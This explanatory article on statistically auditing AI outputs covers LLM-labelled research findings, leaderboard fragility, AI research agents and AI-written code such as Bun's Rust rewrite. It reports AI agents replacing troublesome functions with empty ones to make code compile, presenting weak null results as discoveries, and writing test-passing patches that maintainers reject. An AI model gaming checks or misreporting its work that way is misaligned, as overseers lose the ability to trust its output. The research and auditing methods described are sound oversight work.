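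Dividing the risk limit works only if someone counts every attempt. A producer who takes 20 wrong outputs to 20 different auditors still has up to a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can then mention only the auditor who accepted it.

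## Auditing research conclusions built on many AI judgements

Many social scientists now use language models to sort thousands of texts into categories. They calculate findings from the labels, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. As with the tenancy rulings, auditors can check such a finding much as they would an election, by having people read a sample of the texts.

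### How often AI labels lead to a wrong finding

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often findings change when a model's labels replace human ones. They took 37 labelling tasks, with human-labelled texts, from published social science studies. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families labelled the same texts, using at least five differently worded prompts for each task, and produced 13 million labels.

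The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. For example, they tested whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely than others to treat content moderation as a problem. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels, and compared the conclusions. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference (p below 0.05) where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

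The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, compared with about 53% for labels assigned at random. Where the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26.3% of cases. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in 4.3%. The overall rate weights these two groups equally, so it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3)/2, or about 31%.

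Accurate labels did not guarantee correct findings. On one task, a model scored 93% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, but gave the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. Some models' labels also did worse than labels with the same F1 score and purely random errors, which suggests that the models' mistakes tend to lean in one direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found this pattern in three small open models, which leaned towards "neutral" when labelling tweets about abortion. That test used only 280 tweets on one topic, but the lean appeared in every model and with every style of prompt. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that different models have different biases, so the choice of model affects which way a finding is likely to be wrong.

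Errors were most common near the threshold for significance, as an election auditor would expect of close results. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive in close to 70% of cases. However, the models also made errors far from the threshold. The researchers tried to predict which conclusions would be wrong from the task, the model, its accuracy, the prompt and the closeness of the result, but these factors together explained only 15% of the variation.

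The study has some weaknesses as a guide to current practice. It exaggerates the problem near the significance threshold because it counts a change in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence is almost the same. It also treats the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which the annotators disagreed. Newer models may do better than the GPT-4o generation, although the gains from size were already shrinking. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an error rate only five percentage points below that of an 8-billion-parameter one.

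A researcher can also try different models and prompts until one gives the desired answer. Choosing among the 18 models and their prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none, and could reverse 68.3% of the real differences. With only the seven best models, they could still produce a false difference in about 70% of cases. They recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance. This would work like Pennsylvania's rule that counties submit their totals before the draw.

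#### What the remedies achieved

The study also tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. People could label texts chosen at random, texts on which the model was least confident, or texts on which a second program predicted an error. The analysis could then use only the human labels, mix them with the model's labels, or mix them and apply a statistical correction. Three of these nine combinations ignore the model's labels, and the study tested each of the other six with three ways of choosing the model, for a total of 21.

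Mixing human and AI labels without a correction helped little, and false positives still occurred in 30% to 38% of cases. An analysis of only 100 human labels had a false positive rate of about 10%, lower than that of an analysis with 100,000 AI labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no AI labels reduced the overall error rate to about 20%, the lowest of any remedy on average. The statistical corrections could reduce false positives to the intended 5%, but they raised the share of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

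The corrected methods were therefore like an audit that keeps to its risk limit but often fails to confirm a true claim. They missed true findings partly because the researchers gave every method a fixed number of human labels. Auditors can keep sampling texts until the evidence is strong enough, so they can confirm more of the true findings by reading more.

### An audit of 50,000 labels

Suppose a model labels 50,000 posts about a new law, and 27,500 of the labels (55%) are "negative". The claim is that most of the posts are negative, and the risk limit is 10%. The diluted margin is (27,500 − 22,500)/50,000, or 10%. The claim is false only if at least 2,500 posts (5% of the total) are wrongly labelled "negative". The audit treats human readers' labels as correct. If these match the model's labels on every post drawn, Lindeman and Stark's comparison rule lets the audit stop after 4.8/0.10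 = 48 posts.

Now suppose the model wrongly labelled 1,000 posts (2%) as negative and made no errors in the other direction. The true share is 53%, so the claim is still true. Each error is a two-vote overstatement, which adds 1.4 × 5/0.10 = 70 posts to the required sample. The readers find an error about every 50 posts, so on average the requirement grows by 1.4 posts for every post they read.

The audit can still pass if the errors happen to turn up late. The chance that the first 48 posts contain none is 0.98⁴⁸, or 38%. To include later chances to stop, let z be the probability that the number of posts still needed ever falls by one. A correct label reduces it by one at once, while an error raises it by 69, after which it has to fall by 70. Therefore

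z = 0.98 + 0.02z⁷⁰,

which gives z ≈ 0.9897. The audit starts with 48 posts still needed, so its chance of ever stopping is z⁴⁸, or about 61%. In the other 39% of cases, the readers would have to go through all 50,000 posts to confirm a claim that was true all along.

The rule fails because it depends on two-vote overstatements being rare. At this margin, it works only if there is an average of at most one such error in 70 posts, and a language model can easily make more.

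Auditors can instead use a bet that expects some errors. If they assume that 2% of the posts are wrongly negative, they multiply the gambler's fortune by 0.98/0.95 = 1.0316 for each correct label and by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 for each error. If the claim is false because exactly 5% of the posts are wrong, the average multiplier is

0.95 × 1.0316 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1,

so the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 10%. If the true error rate is 2%, the logarithm of the fortune grows by an average of

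0.98 × ln 1.0316 + 0.02 × ln 0.4 = 0.0121

per post. The fortune reaches 10 after about ln 10/0.0121 = 190 posts. An error now adds only about 30 posts to the required sample, so the readers gain on the requirement as they go.

If the auditors run a polling audit instead and set the bet for a true share of 53%, each negative post multiplies the fortune by 1.06 and any other post by 0.94. The average growth is 0.53 × ln 1.06 + 0.47 × ln 0.94 = 0.0018 per post, so the audit needs about 1,300 posts. It needs about 2,300 if they set the bet for the reported 55%.

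| Method | Posts to read if the labels have no errors | Posts to read if 2% are wrongly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Standard comparison rule | 48 | 39% chance of reading all 50,000 |
| Comparison that expects 2% errors | 75 | about 190 |
| Polling, set for a 53% share | about 550 | about 1,300 |

The auditors do not know the error rate in advance, but they can split the first dollar between two gamblers, one who expects almost no errors and one who expects 2%. The audit then needs 55 posts if the labels are perfect and at most about 250 on average if 2% are wrong. The auditors can also adjust the bet during the audit, as the ALPHA test does.

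#### Errors in both directions

The number of posts an audit must check also depends on the direction of each error. Suppose the model wrongly labelled 2% of the posts as negative and missed the same number of truly negative posts. The errors cancel out, so the true share is still 55%. An audit that offsets overstatements with understatements would need to check about 100 posts with a well-chosen bet. An audit that only counts wrong labels would need about 2,000, because the error rate of 4% is close to the 5% limit.

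Ek, Blom and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More With Less*, studied audits of this second kind, which treat every mismatch as the worst possible error. They found that such audits need only slightly larger samples when errors are rare, but can need much larger ones when many of the errors favour the reported loser. However, auditors need to know only how many wrong units it would take to change the outcome, not how each error affects it. This suits complicated findings, where the effect of a single wrong label may be hard to calculate.

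An audit also has to cover ambiguous texts, which Baumann and colleagues could drop from their experiment. If people disagree about the tone of 2,500 of the posts labelled negative, even checking every post cannot settle whether most are negative.

### Combining AI labels with human ones

Researchers often want a number, such as the share of negative posts, along with a range that shows how uncertain it is. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates the average of the AI labels over all the texts and corrects it using the errors in a random sample that people have also labelled:

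estimate = average AI label over all texts + average of (human label − AI label) over the sample.

In the example above, the AI average is 55%. If people label 1,000 posts and find that the AI wrongly labelled 20 of them negative, the correction is −2 points and the estimate is 53%. The only uncertainty comes from the correction, which has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 points. The 95% range is 53%, plus or minus 0.9 points. Without the AI labels, the same 1,000 human labels would give plus or minus 3.1 points, and it would take about 12,700 human labels to match the combined method. The gain is this large only because the model labels 98% of the posts correctly.

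*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages that apply such corrections to averages, regressions and other common analyses.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, introduced a method called confidence-driven inference, which also decides which texts people should label. The model labels every text and reports how confident it is. Texts with low confidence have a higher chance of going to a person, and the program learns from the results how well the model's confidence predicts its errors. As in the financial audits, errors on texts with a low chance of selection get more weight. For an average, the formula is

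estimate = (1/n) × Σ [λAᵢ + (Hᵢ − λAᵢ)ξᵢ/πᵢ],

where

- n is the number of texts;
- Aᵢ and Hᵢ are the AI and human labels for text i;
- πᵢ is the chance that a person labels the text;
- ξᵢ is 1 if a person does label it and 0 otherwise;
- λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the estimate relies on the AI labels.

With a λ of 0, the estimate ignores the AI labels, so bad labels do little harm. Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on politeness, views on global warming and political bias, and it reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each case. In one of the politeness tests, the ranges calculated from AI labels alone contained the right value 52% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

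Baumann and colleagues tested this method among their 21 remedies, and it was one of those that controlled false positives but missed many real differences. The two results are compatible because Gligorić and colleagues compared the widths of ranges on three topics, while Baumann and colleagues counted yes-or-no conclusions on 37 tasks, some with as few as 25 human labels. The safeguard of setting λ to 0 removes the AI labels from the estimate but does not change how the program chose the texts. If the model was confident about the wrong texts, a few errors with very large weights can make the estimate less precise than one from a plain random sample.

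A correction can also fail if it uses only the model's overall error rate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined claims about how online arguments develop, such as whether one hostile comment leads to another. Labels from language models made it look as if addressing someone as "you" caused a conversation to escalate. The labels agreed well with human labels despite this problem, and correcting for the measured error rates did not remove it, because the result depends on where in the conversation the errors fall. The paper recommends that researchers have humans label a sample that covers each part of the pattern they are studying, and report the result from those labels.

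#### Stopping at any time

Confidence-driven inference assumes researchers decide in advance how many human labels they will collect. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, remove that restriction. Their method produces a range for the true average that researchers can check after every label, with a limited chance that the range ever excludes it. The method uses the same kind of betting argument as an election audit. An imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the average, and the range contains the values that the gambler has not yet won enough to rule out.

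The method collects its first 30 or so human labels on randomly chosen texts. After that, it is more likely to send a text to a person when the AI's output leaves more doubt about what the person will say. Every text keeps some chance of selection, however little doubt the AI's output leaves. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a range 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method.

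### Estimating a number and certifying a conclusion

How much checking it takes to estimate a share depends on how narrow the range has to be, while how much it takes to certify a conclusion depends on the conclusion's margin. If the true share of negative posts is 70%, a range from 65% to 75% is enough to show that they are a majority, but if the true share is 53%, an equally wide range from 48% to 58% is not. In the example with 50,000 posts, the auditors can confirm a majority after checking about 190 posts, without learning whether the share is 52% or 54%.

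*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose among several options, such as which of a company's chatbots gives customers the best service. An AI judge scores every conversation for about a cent, and a person can review one for about 20 cents. The judge might prefer long answers, and so favour a chatbot that gives them regardless of the quality of its service. Ao and colleagues prove that when the bias differs between the options, no number of AI scores can guarantee the right choice. They also prove that averaging the human reviews can mislead if people review only the cases that look doubtful, since those are not typical.

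The method corrects for how cases are selected and directs human reviews to where the AI judge is unreliable and the leading options are still close. It stops when the best option is clearly ahead. In a test on customer support requests, it chose the best model in all 40 trials and reduced the cost of human review by 90%. Unlike an election audit, it starts without a reported winner, so it has to find the best option as well as confirm it.

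#### Searching for failures

Developers often test an AI system on 10 to 50 cases they expect to be difficult for it, choosing each new case after seeing the earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study what such a test can prove. They test the hypothesis that the system performs adequately on every sizeable group of inputs. The auditor bets that the system will perform poorly on groups where it looks weak, and rejects the hypothesis if the winnings from these bets grow large enough.

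Suppose a labelling model should be right at least 90% of the time on every kind of post, and the auditor suspects it is right only 70% of the time on sarcastic ones. Each error multiplies the fortune by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct label multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the model makes six errors on 20 sarcastic posts, the fortune is 3⁶ × 0.78¹⁴, or about 22, enough to reject the hypothesis of at least 90% accuracy at the 5% level. Zhou and colleagues also reached conclusions from as few as 20 cases in some of their tests.

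Finding no failure is much less informative. It can show that this auditor's way of searching is unlikely to find one, but another auditor might look elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing can certify the whole system only in the long run, and only if the auditor's method would eventually find any failure that exists. They also say that such a test cannot measure average performance, because the auditor chose the cases for their difficulty. The six errors on sarcastic posts therefore cannot show whether most of the 50,000 posts are negative. That depends on how many of the posts are sarcastic and in which direction the AI mislabels them.

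### Findings that are not simple shares

Simple subtraction doesn't give the margin for a regression or a ranking, and it can mislead even in a ranked-choice election. Ek and colleagues give an example with 60 ballots in which the margin is one ballot, although Dee beats Ali by 30 votes to 26 in the final round and a tie there would take two changed ballots. Cal was eliminated in the first round with nine votes, just behind Bob with ten. If one of Bob's voters had put Cal first, Bob would have been eliminated instead, Dee would have gone out next, and Ali would have won. An AI analysis that first selects the relevant documents and then labels them can have a similar weak point in the selection step.

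Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a method for finding a small set of observations whose removal would reverse a result. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, the method estimates how much the result would change if each observation had slightly less weight, ranks the observations by this influence and adds up the largest effects. Researchers can then remove those observations and repeat the analysis to see whether the conclusion actually changes.

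Removing less than 1% of the data can reverse the sign and significance of some effects in many published studies, including the Oregon Medicaid experiment, a large randomised trial of public health insurance. This can happen even when the effects look very precise by the usual statistics.

This is possible because a larger sample reduces random noise but does not make a small effect larger compared with the differences between people. Suppose a programme improves the health scores of one million people by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, and the changes follow a bell curve. The average is 20 standard errors above zero, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual test. Yet leaving out the 0.7% of people who improved most would reduce the average to zero. With ten million people, the average would be 63 standard errors above zero, but leaving out the top 0.7% would still reduce it to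 zero.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. These use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a score θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The leaderboard ranks the models by the scores that best fit the votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the votes with the most influence on the gap between two closely ranked models, removed them and recalculated all the scores. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, put a different model at the top of Chatbot Arena.

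If two wrong votes could change which model ranks first, auditors would have to check about 78% of all the votes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two. They would also have trouble finding a record to check the votes against, since a vote expresses one person's preference and the voter may be anonymous. A weaker claim, such as that the top-ranked model is among the best five, may have a larger margin. MT-bench, a leaderboard with expert judges and carefully written questions, was much less sensitive to a few votes. Leaderboards that used AI judges were about as fragile as those that used votes from the public.

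These results show where a few errors would do the most damage, so people can inspect those observations first. They do not show that the rankings or the Oregon findings are wrong. The method looks for the set of observations whose removal would change a conclusion most, and those observations may all be correct.

An audit that uses this result as its margin may exceed its risk limit. To keep to the limit, auditors need a number of errors that is certainly too small to change the outcome. The method instead finds a set of observations large enough to change it and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, can miss smaller sets. If it finds two votes that reverse a ranking, the ranking is certainly fragile, but if the smallest set it finds has 2,000 observations, the true margin could still be 500, and an audit based on 2,000 would stop too early. Removing an observation also has a different effect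 from correcting it. In the example with 50,000 posts, removing 5,000 negative posts would produce a tie, but so would relabelling 2,500.

### Studies with correct data and the wrong conclusion

An audit of the labels compares the reported finding with what correct labels would show. If the study has some other flaw, checking every label will still confirm the wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers find that 53% of posts were negative after a new law passed, up from 45% before, and conclude that the law made people angrier. All the labels may be right, but if the website changed its software in the same month to show more angry posts, the law may have had no effect. The software change is a confounder, meaning another possible explanation for the difference, and it isn't recorded in the data. The posts may also come from a few very active users, or their tone may be a poor measure of what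 the public thinks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe AI research that failed for reasons of this kind. They took the main research questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An AI agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model credit, computers for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

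The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason and drawn conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but rejected them after tests on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. The agents presented finding no effect as a discovery, even though their tests were too weak to detect an effect.

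Suppose an agent compares two methods on 30 examples each, and their true success rates are 60% and 50%. A standard significance test would miss this difference about 88% of the time. An auditor who reran all 60 examples would get the same results and find no errors. The mistakes are using only 30 examples per method and concluding that the methods are equally good, and neither is a unit the auditor could sample.

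More checking by AI did not solve the problem either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the authors later made. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents added caveats to their findings and continued with the same approach. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and each finished with more than half of its model credit unspent.

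The experiment covered only two papers, so it cannot show how often AI agents fail in this way. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may have better judgement.

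Someone therefore has to review a study's design separately, and this review has no known risk limit. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

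## Auditing AI-written code

Auditors can read a program's code, and they can also run it to see what it does, which they cannot do with the design of a study. They could therefore sample lines, files or runs, and the unit they choose determines which claims the sample can support.

### Files and runs

Suppose an AI system writes a 1,000-file program, and the claim is that nothing in it can destroy a user's data. One bad line would make the claim false. A reader who examines a random 5% of the files has a 5% chance of opening the one with the bad line, and must then recognise the bug. Sampling lines instead of files doesn't help, because a random 5% of the lines has the same chance of including the bad one, and a line is harder to judge without the code around it. Some bugs involve more than one file. If one file records a distance in feet and another reads it as metres, each may look correct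 by itself.

The claim might instead be that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. The natural unit to audit is then a run of the program. If auditors draw runs at random from real use, such as from a log of customers' requests, they can treat the runs like ballots. A bug that spoils 2% of requests will spoil about 2% of the sample, wherever it is in the code.

The checker still has to know what each run should have produced. A crash is obvious, but a tax program that prints the wrong amount looks normal until someone works out the right one. Counting failed runs also gives a misspelt menu the same weight as a deleted database. If some failures do far more harm than others, auditors need a separate claim about the more harmful ones.

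### The rule of three

Suppose the claim is false, so the program fails on at least 1 use in 1,000. The chance that n random runs all succeed is then at most 0.999ⁿ. For this to be no more than 5%, n must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 runs without a failure therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. This number comes from the missed-error formula, with runs as the units. For a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the number of clean runs needed is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

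| Claim: fails on fewer than | Clean runs needed | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 uses | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million uses | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion uses | 3 billion | 95 years |

The size of the program doesn't appear in the formula, so a million lines of code need no more runs than a thousand lines.

Auditors who want to allow for a few failures can base their bet on an expected failure rate above zero, as in the audit of 50,000 labels. At an expected rate of 1 failure in 5,000 runs, the program passes after about 3,740 runs if none fails, and each failure adds about 2,000 runs. But developers usually want to fix any failure they find, and the count of runs restarts after a fix, as it does for any revised output.

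### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that this kind of testing cannot show that software is safe enough to control an aircraft. In one example, a system's probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹, which works out to about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. A system that just met this standard would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

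Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly failures became rarer as developers fixed bugs. These models still need far too much testing to establish such low rates. The second is to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions together. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only once in 10¹⁰ hours. But in a 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found far more shared failures than chance would produce. To prove that failures are unrelated at this level, engineers would have to run the long tests on the combined system that the shortcut was meant to avoid. The same objection applies at least as strongly to several versions written by one AI model.

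Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They calculated that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running for another t hours.

Later researchers accepted the arithmetic and looked for other evidence to add to the tests. Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) considered a pair of programs that fails only if both programs fail, where one is simple enough that it may have no faults. Suppose tests show that the complex program fails on at most 1 use in 10,000, and engineers put the chance that the simple one has any fault at 1 in 1,000. Even if a faulty simple program failed whenever the complex one did, the pair would fail on at most 1 use in 10 million. The two numbers can be multiplied because whether the simple program has a fault doesn't depend on which use comes next.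 The weak point is the 1 in 1,000, which is a judgement and isn't based on a sample.

Aviation regulators also rely on more than tests. According to Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), critical functions such as flight control must fail no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and the DO-178 standard requires developers to document and trace every stage of their work. The paper reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard. That record excludes crashes in which the software correctly followed a dangerous specification, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

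Levy and Perl want a similar regime for AI systems, in which a regulator sets an acceptable failure rate and a statistical tool tests whether a system meets it. The tool makes many small random changes to an input and records, for each one, how confident a neural network is in the wrong answer it rates most likely. It then fits a bell curve to those scores and estimates the failure rate from the curve's tail. This method can estimate rates far below 1 in 1,000 from a modest sample, but only by assuming that the curve's shape holds where there are no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails. On networks of 300 neurons, the estimates came within 1% of the exact answer, but that is little evidence about events as rare as one in a billion. The method also would not apply to most AI-written code, which produces no confidence scores.

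### Inputs that change and inputs that attackers choose

A sample of runs supports a claim only about the mix of uses it came from. If pᵢ is the share of uses of type i, and fᵢ is the program's failure rate on that type, the overall failure rate is

p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ.

Clean runs limit this sum for the shares at the time of the audit. They do not limit each fᵢ.

Suppose an AI-written billing program fails on every invoice in yen, and 1 invoice in 10,000 is in yen. The claim that it fails on fewer than 1 use in 1,000 is true, and a sample of 3,000 invoices has a 74% chance of including none in yen. Then the company opens an office in Tokyo, and yen invoices rise to 20% of the total. The program now fails on 1 use in 5, although nobody has changed its code.

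An attacker who discovers the fault can send only yen invoices, which raises the failure rate to 100%. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real flaw that ordinary use would rarely expose. Bun, which Jarred Sumner created, is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. When it made a secure connection, it could check the server's certificate against a name in the request's header instead of the address it was contacting. The two usually match, but many programs fill in that header with user input, so an outsider could choose the name.

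Levy and Perl's proposed certificate covers accidental failures and explicitly excludes attacks. For a security claim, auditors would have to search for the worst input, because an attacker can choose what to feed the program. A random sample is a poor way to find that input. Random sampling is a good defence against a producer who hides false units in a fixed list, because the auditors choose which units to check.

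### Comparing a program with a trusted version

When a new program replaces one that people already trust, auditors can use the old program as the record. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large example. In May 2026, Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code, in 1,448 files, from the programming language Zig to Rust, because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that Bun had kept having. Up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in model use. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

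The record had two parts, the old Zig code and Bun's existing tests. The tests are written in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On one Linux system, the test suite had 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 individual checks.

At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code. According to Sumner, these reviewers saw only the proposed change, not its author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. The agents then fixed failures until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, read much of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies.

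This was closer to a full check than to a sample, since the agents reviewed every line and ran every test. Even so, by 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. His team had fixed them all. He explains four:

- The translation put a necessary step inside a Rust command that disappears from the finished product. The step worked in developers' test builds but never ran for users, which sometimes broke the automatic reloading of web pages.
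- The old code ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, while the new code crashed on it.
- An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.
- Bun printed part of a formatting code as ordinary text, so the package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

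Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A reviewer who compares the two versions sees a match, so reading more lines would not have helped much. The AI reviewers were also all copies of the model that wrote the code, so they were probably prone to missing the same errors.

The tests missed these bugs too. Developers had chosen the 60,624 tests, and few of them may resemble a project with 300,000 long file names. If the tests had been random draws from real use, passing them all would have shown that Bun fails on fewer than about 1 use in 20,000. The agents had also worked for days to make those particular tests pass, which is like telling election officials which precincts the auditors will count and letting them correct those totals first. At one point the agents took an instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace troublesome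 functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions.

To match a comparison audit more closely, auditors could draw random inputs from real use after the code is final, run both the old and new versions on each, and compare the results. The old version's output serves as the reference, so each check takes almost no effort. If the results were identical for 3,000 inputs, the auditors could conclude that the versions differ on fewer than 1 use in 1,000.

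Prisma, which has a product built on Bun, made one such comparison by running the same script on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 repetitions, while the new version's peaked at about 118 mebibytes over 4,096 repetitions. Prisma chose the script because it had already exposed a fault in the old version, so the result shows that the fault was gone but doesn't measure how often the versions differ.

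Comparing the new program with the old one also doesn't test whether the new one is correct. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, and a comparison would flag each fix as a discrepancy. But the agents copied at least one old error, an off-by-one count, which a comparison would miss until some other change exposed it.

The new version has since had heavy use. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since 17 June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding Rust file names in his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. That is reassuring about common failures, but users don't report every fault, and other programs use Bun differently. Bun 1.4 was the first official release in Rust, and version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with fixes for 202 issues. That total is not a count of translation errors, because every Bun release also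 fixes older faults.

Sumner's team has also added fuzzing, in which a program automatically generates unusual inputs and looks for crashes. The fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times, leading to about 15 fixes. The rule of three doesn't apply to those runs, because the fuzzer generates inputs likely to cause trouble rather than the ones users send. Like other targeted checks, fuzzing improves the program but doesn't give a failure rate.

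### Passing tests and acceptable code

Most AI-written code has no trusted earlier version to compare it with, so developers often judge it by whether it passes a set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how far passing tests is from meeting the standards of the people in charge of a project. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it into "main" makes it part of the official version.

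METR collected solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 of the AI-written patches. The maintainers came from three projects, and the patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. The projects had already merged all 47 human-written patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

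The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' maintainer scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

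Some of the rejected patches had only poor style, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem. The opposite mistake, where a valid solution fails the tests, seems to be rarer. METR showed the maintainers a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where this had happened, though it did not choose the patches at random. OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests it found in its own reviews partly to developers writing tests for one specific change.

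The size of the gap may be out of date, since the newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and METR warns that later models might perform differently. The models also had one attempt each, while a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer objects. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems. It found weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading models of each period.

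Passing the tests and being fit to use should remain different standards even if the gap between them has shrunk. A computer can check whether every patch passes the tests, but people have to judge whether the patches are fit to use. Auditors can combine the two checks. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 patches, 8,000 pass the tests, and maintainers accept 200 of a random sample of 400 from those 8,000. Then about 40% of all the patches, plus or minus 4 points, would both pass the tests and satisfy the maintainers.

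The 68% figure suggests that checkers reject some good patches. Suppose 70% of a system's patches are good, and the claim is that most of them are. If maintainers reject every bad patch but accept only 68% of the good ones, they will accept 47.6% overall. The audit would probably never confirm the claim, although it is true by a wide margin. Dividing by 68%, as METR does, corrects for this only if maintainers are equally strict with good patches from AI systems and from people. Auditors could avoid some of the problem by agreeing in advance on which faults count as errors, as election officials do with ambiguous marks on ballots.

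### Checks that expose an error anywhere

For some computations, a check can combine all the units so that an error in any one of them is likely to show. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a check for whether a matrix C, a square table of numbers, is the product of two others, A and B.

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications and produces a million entries. Suppose an AI-written program gets one entry wrong. If auditors recalculate 20 entries chosen at random, their chance of finding the error is 20 in a million.

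Freivalds's test works differently:

1. Toss a coin for each column of C to make a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they match, repeat with a new r.

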